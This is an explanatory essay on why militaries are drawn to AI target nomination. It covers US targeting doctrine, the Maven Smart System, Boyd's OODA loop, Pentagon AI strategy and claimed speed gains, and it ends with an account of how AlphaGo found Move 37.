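# Why militaries are tempted to let AI nominate targets: speed, data and the hope of surprising strategies

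## How targets are nominated and where AI enters

Target nomination is the step in military targeting at which someone proposes a person, place or object as a target, before anyone has approved a strike on it. For most of its history, analysts did this by reading reports, studying photographs and drawing up lists. Since 2017 the United States has been moving parts of that work into software that uses AI. US officials give its main platform, the Maven Smart System (MSS), much of the credit for the pace of American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran.

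Nomination matters because commanders can consider, and if necessary reject, only the targets that their staff put forward. Later checks also start from the description written when the target first went on a list.

### One target through the cycle

Suppose a US-led force is fighting a country with mobile ballistic missiles, and satellite images show tanker trucks stopping at a walled warehouse outside a port. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, describes the steps the force would follow as a cycle of six phases that may overlap.

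The cycle begins with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation. The commander sets the objectives (here, to stop the missile launches), the priorities among kinds of target, and the rules on who may validate a target.

In the second phase, target development, analysts study the missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, fuel stores and roads. They estimate how much the system depends on the warehouse, how fast the enemy could replace it, and how well the system's reserves and defences would help it withstand an attack. If the warehouse seems worth pursuing, it becomes a "target development nomination", and the analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse moves to a list of candidate targets.

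Two checks with similar names follow. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a supposed missile fuel store actually belongs to a chemicals merchant. Agencies outside the command, such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, help with this. Vetting is optional, and the commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may have civilian as well as military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the risky cases. The commander may still strike if the agencies doubt the intelligence. Pentagon documents seem to have differed on whether vetting is required, since Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes a manual under which a target had to go through it. Because vetting depends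 on someone suspecting an error, a wrong entry that looks routine may never be vetted.

As a standard step, a board validates the proposed target with advice from a military lawyer. It confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A validated target then goes on the joint target list or, if some restriction applies, the restricted list. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

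The second kind of nomination takes place only now. The commanders of the air, land and sea components, and some other bodies, pick the validated targets they want struck in a given period. Staff merge these requests into one prioritised list for the joint force commander to approve. The draft often holds more targets than the force can strike, so planners draw a "cut line" where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. A target that ranks below the line may not be struck, even though it is on the list.

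The remaining phases turn the list into strikes. Planners decide which part of the warehouse to hit and which weapon to use, and estimate the harm to its surroundings. The component commanders assign forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess whether it achieved the intended effect. Their findings inform the next round of targeting.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 72-hour planning cycle for air strikes, from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 of those hours, and the list locks 36 hours before execution. Staffs have done much of this work in Excel and PowerPoint, with different commands holding different copies. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while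 another works from the previous day's file, civilians can be killed. A fair assessment of AI would compare it with this flawed process.

### Targets that will not wait

The warehouse stays where it is, so it suits what the doctrine calls deliberate targeting. A missile launcher that has just driven out of the warehouse gate falls under dynamic targeting, which covers targets that analysts knew about but had not scheduled, as well as ones that nobody expected. Dynamic targeting normally takes place within the current 24 hours, and staff work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to these targets but accept less detail, as long as the available intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for a strike.

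Commanders can prepare for some fleeting targets by designating them "time-sensitive" in advance and accepting a higher risk in order to strike quickly. These may include mobile missiles, a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction or a wanted enemy leader. NATO's definition of a target includes people and groups. The United States has entered a reservation to it, saying that its own definition is narrower, though US doctrine also lists military leaders among possible targets.

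The faster, dynamic process can handle only a few targets because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, air forces hold back only a small number of aircraft for emergent tasks. When dozens of planned targets suddenly become urgent, there are too many for this process, and it is too late to rewrite the deliberate plan. This is one of the gaps that military buyers hope AI will close. Outsiders can't easily study how staffs handle such cases because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

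### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" now covers a programme that includes software for recognising targets in images. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which people see and use the results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is a detailed public account.

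MSS starts by merging data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. MSS can combine material such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The Pentagon's AI chief estimated that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. At the invented warehouse, they might box each tanker truck and count the arrivals. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming or correcting the labels. The box alone does not nominate a target; in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and puts it forward.

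From there the software helps to set priorities and match targets with the means of striking them. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the outcome on the same screen. For the Army, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, MSS passes the target data and fire orders directly to artillery units once a human has approved them. They expect "weaponeering" for air strikes, which means deciding which munition will do the desired damage to a particular structure, to go on needing experienced people. Predicting what a bomb will do to a reinforced roof is much harder than finding the nearest aircraft with enough fuel.

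Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added later. An analyst can question them in ordinary English, upload documents for them to work through, or ask for possible courses of action, which a commander may adopt, change or reject. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said that they can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. In the warehouse example, an analyst might ask where else the same tankers have stopped this month and what the force could do about it. These accounts call for some caution because much of the public detail comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, and CSIS notes that a 2023 demonstration showed planned features in an invented scenario.

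The supplier of the language model is also changing. MSS had relied on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When CSIS published its account, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude in MSS.

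### How widely it is used

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on 22 September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures don't measure how many people nominate targets with the platform, since its functions extend well beyond targeting. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026, and CSIS lists NATO allies among the users.

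The Pentagon has also moved to make MSS permanent. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, it become a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget. On 22 September Harper was still describing the change as an instruction, and whether it took effect on time remains unconfirmed. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, which suggests that the department intends to follow through.

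### Detecting, ranking and recommending

It helps to keep apart three jobs that MSS performs on one screen, because different evidence bears on each.

Detecting produces a factual claim, such as that a tanker truck is standing at certain coordinates. An analyst can often check the claim against the image, and testers can count the errors. Ranking depends partly on what the commander wants. An analyst cannot tell from a photograph whether a warehouse matters more than a radar station, and a system that identifies both correctly can still put them in the wrong order. Recommending goes further because the software proposes an action. Until someone tries the action, people can judge it only by comparing it with the alternatives. The argument that people cannot look at all the data applies mostly to detecting. The hope that a machine will find a plan no officer would have thought of depends on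 recommending, and skill at detecting trucks is very little evidence that a system can recommend well.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military AI often fail against another. They distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. In their view, both can make the same mistakes, but only nomination lets people offload the decision with the most moral weight, the choice of whom or what to attack. Even when a person formally decides, the way a system presents its proposal may incline that person to accept it.

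Their main examples are Israeli. Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on signs such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details may be inaccurate. If the accounts are right, though, Lavender does more of the nominating than MSS does in its public demonstrations. In those demonstrations, a user picks out an object that the software has found, whereas Lavender produces a ranked list of people who are already proposed as targets.

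### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All of these are AI decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends but formally leaves the decision to a person. US policy deals separately with weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, governs them and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator", although the glossary still defines an operator as a person. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

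People who argue about these systems more often speak of a "loop", meaning the cycle of choosing and engaging a target. The two vocabularies line up roughly:

| Common term | What the person does | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each engagement before it happens | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can step in to stop an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
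| Human off the loop | Activates the system and then has no part in individual engagements | Autonomous weapon without such supervision |

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a formation of enemy tanks but doesn't approve a shot at each tank.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It does not mention MSS, but it would seem to exclude a platform for intelligence and planning. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritising selected ones, so the same function can fall inside or outside the policy depending on whether it belongs to a weapon or to separate software. The practical difference is reduced because semi-autonomous weapons are already exempt from the senior-level review that many autonomous ones must pass. However, they must still undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions, which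 the directive does not require for decision-support software.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. This promise to keep a human in the loop concerns the last step. An officer who approves every strike may still be choosing only among targets that software found, ranked and matched to a weapon.

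## The argument from speed and data

Officers and officials who want software to find and rank targets say that the older process is too slow to catch an enemy who keeps moving, and that the people in it never look at most of what their sensors collect. Both complaints predate today's AI, and the first draws on the briefings of an American fighter pilot.

### Getting inside the loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, thought of conflict as two sides each repeating a cycle in which they observe what is happening, orient themselves by working out what it means, decide what to do, and act. The result gives them something new to observe. Strategists call this the OODA loop, after the stages' initials. In Boyd's diagram of the loop in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation is the most crowded stage, where new information combines with earlier experience, cultural traditions and genetic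 heritage. He labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test" of it.

Boyd compared the American F-86 with the Soviet-built MiG-15 in the Korean War, and also compared two American prototypes that competed in 1974. He concluded that the side that can handle the quickest rate of change survives. He saw the same pattern in the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and in Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in 1976. In charts reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2010), he advised working at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, getting inside the enemy's "time cycle or loop".

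In a hypothetical example, Blue needs 4 hours to get from a fresh look at the battlefield to a strike, and Red needs 12.

| Time | Blue (4-hour cycle) | Red (12-hour cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Sees Red's fuel depot and starts planning | Sees Blue's guns in a wood and starts planning |
| 10:00 | Strikes the depot and moves its guns out of the wood | Is still planning to shell the wood |
| 14:00 | Strikes the bridge that Red's replacement fuel must cross | Has to finish the old plan or start again |
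| 18:00 | Strikes the fuel trucks queuing at another crossing | Shells the wood, which has stood empty for eight hours |

Red's strike is based on information that is 12 hours old. Red could abandon its plan at 10:00, when the depot burns, but then it can't strike before 22:00, and Blue will have acted three more times by then. If Red's commander starts again after every surprise, Red never strikes. Blue is inside Red's loop in the sense that each of Blue's moves arrives before Red has finished responding to the last one.

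Boyd cared less about the burnt fuel than about the state of mind of Red's commander. A force that moves faster than its enemy can follow looks unpredictable, which confuses the enemy. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, opens with his advice to enmesh the adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Part of the theory's appeal is that an enemy in that condition may collapse before anyone has to destroy his army.

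The US Air Force has long planned its strikes on a timetable closer to Red's. In *Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control of Air Power*, Voke (2019) notes that deliberate planning typically begins between 24 and 72 hours before an operation, and sometimes earlier. Voke, an Air Force major who had deployed ten times on counterterrorism missions, grants that this worked in the 1991 Gulf War, over Kosovo and in Afghanistan, which were relatively small wars against weaker opponents. He doubts it would work against an enemy of similar strength, and quotes Boyd on tempo to explain why.

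He proposes giving AI part of the work at almost every stage, including finding targets, ranking them, assigning forces and assessing results. He hopes the long targeting cycle could then become a loop that updates continually and at varying speeds. He wants to set the enemy "back on their heels" with several problems at once, so that they are always reacting. *Maven*, an article in the Marine newsletter Compass Points, makes the same link when it calls the system "an OODA Loop technology".

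Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, reaches a similar view from naval theory in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. The oldest rule of fighting at sea is to strike effectively first, because a ship that takes the first good hit may never fire back. He argues that firepower and surveillance have now made the rule apply on land, in the air and elsewhere. He is wary of trusting a machine's plans, but he counts the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions among the most critical capabilities a force can have.

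Nomination is an obvious place to try to save time. Even when final approval is quick, the whole force can move no faster than its staff can find and describe targets.

### "Decision advantage" becomes policy

The Pentagon's name for what Blue has is decision advantage. In its everyday sense, this means being able to understand a situation and act on it sooner and better than the opponent. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) made it the stated purpose of military AI and defined it as "a competitive condition" with five outcomes:

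- knowing what is happening on the battlefield and what it means
- planning and using forces in ways that adapt to events
- kill chains that are quick and accurate and keep working under attack
- supply and repair that can withstand disruption
- efficient day-to-day administration across the department

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Of the five outcomes, only the one about kill chains directly concerns strikes, and another concerns office work. Officials in 2023 also wanted leaders to "make better decisions faster". They drew the department's needs as a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top.

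When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched the strategy, she said the department was adopting AI "because it gives us even better decision advantage than we already have today", the news site ExecutiveGov reported. Her chief AI officer, Craig Martell, told the Pentagon's news service that the department had chosen not to name a handful of AI weapons that would beat its adversaries, because what wins today might not win tomorrow. It wanted to build an organisation that could keep adopting new tools, he said in the story, which Joint Base San Antonio carried.

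The emphasis had changed by 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and he did not use the phrase "decision advantage".

Hegseth meant two kinds of speed. One was Boyd's tempo, the pace of fighting, and he wanted the armed forces to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". But most of his orders concern the other kind, how quickly the department buys and fields software. He wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" would be able to waive any requirement not set in statute. He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".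 He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to do what people intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement among offices.

One of his seven lead projects, "Agent Network", bears directly on targeting. It is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks with some independence) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes nominating targets.

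Two months later, in a memo of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered MSS to become a program of record and presented the platform as the means of keeping a "data-driven decision advantage". He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the cornerstone of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services and with allies. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes from the memo at length.

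In 2023, AI was one of several tools that would help people decide well, whereas Feinberg placed it at the centre of how the armed forces would command. Bloomberg (2026) reported that, as well as making the case for speed, he argued that formal status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for MSS's performance.

### Rivals and deadlines

Blue's advantage in the timeline depends on being faster than Red. If Red also learns to act within 4 hours, Blue is no longer inside Red's loop, and if Red gets down to 2 hours, Red has the advantage. The argument from speed therefore depends heavily on what rivals are expected to do, and its proponents expect them to adopt AI whatever the United States decides.

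The 2023 strategy rests partly on this premise. Officials wrote that China and other competitors had "widely communicated their intentions to field AI for military advantage". Voke cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a Chinese statement that the country must seize the initiative. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, writes that China wants to use the technology to merge data, process information and analyse intelligence, much the same jobs that MSS does.

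Chinese strategists write of "intelligentized warfare", which means building AI into command, information processing and planning as well as into weapons. Watson, who works at a US defence institute that studies the Asia-Pacific, describes its goal in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* as orienting and acting before an adversary can respond, which is nearly the same as Boyd's idea. She expects advantage to pass from the side that can destroy more to the side that can "decide faster without losing control".

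If the premise holds, caution puts a military at a disadvantage. An American commander might prefer a 12-hour cycle with more time for checking, but this would be too risky unless the enemy was equally slow. Neither side can easily tell how advanced the other's software is, so each has reason to assume the worst and speed up, even if both would be content with a slower contest.

Some targets can also be hit only for a limited time. The missile launcher that drove out of the warehouse in the earlier example might be able to fire, pack up and reach a tunnel within 40 minutes. Staff must find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and engage it. If each of these five steps takes ten minutes, the weapon lands after 50 minutes on an empty road. If software halves the time for the first four, the weapon lands after 30 minutes without the aircraft flying any faster, while the launcher is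 still in the open. Watson argues more generally that an enemy's sanctuary shrinks when the time to adapt shrinks, even though the weapons are no more destructive.

Incoming missiles leave even less time. One flying at the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about a minute, and an attacker may send many at once, so no staff could hold a validation board for each. Armed forces accepted automation for missile defence long ago. Beckett lists the multinational Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper and Israel's Iron Dome among the systems that can detect, identify, track, select and attack targets.

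These defences shoot at objects in flight, which is a much narrower task than nominating a building or a person. But because a defender has a limited stock of interceptors, stopping the next salvo requires somebody to find and nominate the launchers before they move, and the 40-minute deadline applies again.

### More data than people can look at

Speed is a bigger problem because staffs don't have enough people to look at everything that comes in. The think tank CSIS recounts that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites.

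At that rate the company would need about 31,000 full-time analysts to keep up, because each year brings 365 days of pictures and each day's pictures would take one analyst 85 years. Maxar has since launched more satellites, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's do. Hiring could not close a gap this large, so either a machine takes the first look or most of the pictures go unseen.

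According to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, even when analysts had the information they needed, it was scattered across systems that did not connect. Before the new tools, he said in March 2026, his people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together".

His figure is an estimate from memory, but it explains the high hopes for this software. Three per cent of a ten-hour shift is 18 minutes. If software only halved the time spent gathering data, it would free nearly five hours, and the analyst could spend some 17 times as long thinking about targets. On this view, AI gives people more time for judgement. Much of the saving would come from putting the data in one place, which takes less machine intelligence than recognising a tank. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and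 AI officer, recalled that before MSS people were "literally moving detections left and right" between systems by hand.

With language models, the argument covers text as well as pictures. Beckett repeats a story from General Stanley McChrystal's memoirs about a supply closet in Baghdad that held a four-foot mound of unexamined intelligence material. A model can at least read such a pile and point to the pages a person should see.

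Beckett, an Air Force Reserve officer, writes mainly about the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which the US military calls Operation Inherent Resolve. He wanted to know why deliberate targeting had fallen behind an enemy with no air force and few heavy weapons. He interviewed five officers, from lieutenant colonel to major general, who had seen the process firsthand, and compared their accounts with published ones.

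Four of the five thought the standard process had been too slow. One said his staff waited weeks for US Central Command to approve their choice of weapons. Another counted at least seven bodies that vetted each target. Different offices repeated the same intelligence review, choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm. Early in the campaign, the vetting took place at Central Command's headquarters, nearly 7,000 miles from Baghdad. A general who served there recalled that each target took several days of coordination with other US agencies and the Iraqis.

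Meanwhile, intelligence arrived faster than the staff could absorb it. A strike cell might follow four or five video feeds at once, along with intercepted communications, informants' reports, and friendly and hostile fire. Dana Pittard, a general who had commanded in Iraq, wrote with Wes Bryant that the steady flow often produced inaccurate information. The cell eventually invented its own procedure, "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and could produce a strike in as little as three hours.

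Beckett blames the backlog on too few intelligence staff, too few surveillance aircraft and too much repeated vetting. He thinks AI could ease all three problems. It could do the first sift of the data, and sensors that recognise targets by themselves could find more targets per flight. He suggests that such sensors could also speed up the current vetting process or "potentially even abolish" it. He still wants a human to decide every use of lethal fire.

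Five interviews are a small sample, and Beckett accepts that political objectives and rules of engagement caused some of the delay. Software would not have made Iraqi ministers or coalition partners answer sooner. His account is still valuable because it covers a real campaign, and because the shortcut shows that staff under pressure find a faster process, with or without AI, when the official one can't keep up.

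The people who built Maven also had a humanitarian reason for wanting more of the data reviewed. They believed that AI could make war more precise and save lives, according to Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding. How'd we get here?*, a radio interview with the journalist Katrina Manson. Unwatched video might reveal a family who moved in next door to a launcher, as well as the launcher itself.

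### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most quoted evidence for this argument comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", and it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. John Cogbill, a later deputy, told MeriTalk (2024) that the exercises at first had a single purpose, which was for the staff to gather surveillance data over a broad area, use AI to identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain".

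*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors developed MSS through these exercises. Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They started with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers then had 90 days to improve the software before the next exercise. Some engineers sat beside the soldiers during the exercises, taught them to use the system and noted what annoyed them.

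The corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Probasco says is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used roughly 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

Output per person therefore improved by a factor of a hundred. The corps equalled an old standard with far fewer people, but the comparison does not show that it worked any faster than the 2003 cell. Probasco reports that Kurilla judged the project by "the efficiency of targeting", and the headline result is a measure of efficiency. Army leaders then set a goal for speed. They want firing units to be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose it.

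Probasco, a former naval officer at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was well placed to see the work, though she was not an outside auditor. Her study came out of a formal agreement between CSET, a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and the corps itself. The corps shared data from MSS, and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. The sentence about 20 and 2,000 people has no footnote, and she explains that details of the system were not appropriate to publish.

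Probasco gives no accuracy figures, such as how many of the nominated targets were real or how many real targets the system missed. She does report that soldiers noticed when changing weather made the algorithms worse, and that they sometimes switched them off. An exercise also has no enemy trying to deceive the sensors and no civilians at risk in the target area. It is unclear whether "performance" means targets handled per hour or something else, and whether the 20 include the contractors' engineers. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and their work made the small cell possible.

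Later accounts repeat the comparison without adding a second test. CSIS quotes it from Probasco, and CSET cites her again in the 2026 summary of its air tasking study. Meanwhile, the exercises have grown. In December 2025 the corps was trying out new drones and defences against small drones while sharing targeting data through MSS, according to the Department of War.

### Ten times faster, then five times more

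Officials have also claimed that AI makes targeting faster. The best-known figures come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models. In an interview for Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, the official said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster.

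If the second gain multiplies the first, targeting is now 50 times as fast as before. The wording also allows a more modest reading, and the published account gives neither the starting point nor the part of the process the official meant. CSIS separately says that the 1,000 or more targets US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before MSS. That figure counts strikes in a day, which a force can raise by flying more aircraft as well as by deciding faster.

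Admiral Brad Cooper, who led that campaign, made the boldest claim when he wrote in March 2026 that AI tools could finish in seconds work that once took hours or even days. This is quite believable for a single task, such as searching a month of images for one kind of truck, but the whole cycle shrinks by much less. In the 72-hour air planning cycle, staff spend about 24 hours developing and nominating targets. If AI made that stage ten times as fast, it would take about two and a half hours, and the cycle would still last about 50 hours.

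Enthusiasts take this as a reason to use AI in the other stages too. CSET's analysts argue that decision-support software could allow a rethink of the decades-old 72-hour timetable, and that it could also help with artillery units' ammunition supply. They think the main obstacle is getting at the data in individual units' files, which is harder than writing the software.

All these figures come from people who run, build or oversee the systems. Outsiders can't time a classified process, so this sourcing doesn't make the figures false. But nobody has published a test in which two similar staffs handled the same targets, one with MSS and one without.

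### The institutional pull

A military can want this technology for reasons that have little to do with any particular enemy. The simplest is that it may need fewer staff. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, a headquarters can reassign the others or run several targeting cells instead of one. CSET's analysts say supply and air planning could also run with "less manpower" while keeping quality and human judgement.

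Budget rules also encourage the use of AI. Hegseth ordered a review of the funding of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. He told the department to collect figures on how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. He also gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects of its own, which his officials would rank by speed and impact. An officer who wants money for next year's exercise now has a good reason to include AI, even if the old method was working.

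Program-of-record status adds to this because it brings a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS hadn't strictly needed the status, but that it signaled to the services that they should take on the training and maintenance. She thought somebody had needed to push them to do so. She also worried that the status might stifle the loose, experimental way of working that had made the system popular.

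The suppliers also have an obvious commercial interest. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for MSS, capped at $480 million, and a year later it raised the cap to nearly $1.3 billion. Probasco thought the company had wanted the new status and imagined it was "pretty good for business". A former senior defence official warned that if MSS became the platform on which all the others ran, the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, was close to the vice president. Palantir replied that it was proud to support the armed forces and referred questions to the Pentagon.

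In interviews for her 2024 study, Probasco heard of firms that had worked on MSS before they had a contract, or at a loss. Some did so out of a sense of mission, and others because the technical problem interested them or because solving it might improve their own products. Whatever their motives, the firms that sell the system often employ the people who understand it best and who advise the Army on what it could do next.

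Commanders also have a more personal motive, the fear of missing a target. A launcher that escapes may fire on their own troops an hour later, and if the software had flagged it and nobody acted, investigators would find the time-stamped alert. This motive is inferred from commanders' incentives, not drawn from a survey of officers. Hegseth made a similar judgement for the whole department when he ranked the danger of being slow above the danger of being wrong. Pressure on commanders can also favour caution, as it did for Pittard, who took anxious calls from the embassy, the State Department and intelligence agencies before strikes in Iraq.

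## The argument from surprise: AlphaGo's Move 37

The argument from speed and data is that AI can do the staff's existing work faster and more thoroughly. Some strategists hope it could also propose plans that no staff would have drawn up, even with unlimited time. Their favourite example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in a game of Go.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. AlphaGo won four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*. In the second game AlphaGo, playing black, made the 37th move, which became known as Move 37.

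### How AlphaGo found the move

No computer can search every possible game of Go. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so the number of possible sequences has some 360 digits. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at DeepMind narrowed the search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal settings.

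The policy network narrows the choice of moves by estimating, for each legal move, the probability that a human expert would play it. The team collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an internet server, set a million aside for testing and trained the network on the other 28.4 million. (Some later accounts mistakenly give the figure as 30 million games.) On positions it had not seen, the network's top guess matched the expert's move 57 per cent of the time.

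The value network estimates from a position alone who will win, so AlphaGo does not have to play every line out to the end. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. So they took a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it after wins and losses, until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. This stronger copy then played itself 30 million times, and the value network learned from one position in each game.

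During a match, AlphaGo took its suggestions from a policy network that had learned only from humans. Self-play had improved a copy of this network, but the original worked better for suggesting moves, presumably because human experts consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play influenced the choice of move through the value network.

This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the version that played Lee five months later was similar in most respects. The later version's networks were larger, and its value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself.

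A procedure called tree search combines the networks. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, then uses that average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

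AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The policy network produces this kind of number, which was a prediction of what people would play and did not measure the move's quality. The formula shows how the search could override that prediction. Suppose the most popular move in some position has a probability of 40 per cent. At first its bonus is 4,000 times as large as that of a 1-in-10,000 move, so the search looks there. After 3,999 visits the popular move's bonus has shrunk to 0.40 ÷ 4,000, or 0.0001, the same as the untried move's. From then on the simulated results matter more than popularity. If the unlikely move leads to positions with a better chance of winning, the search keeps returning to it, and it can end up as the most visited.

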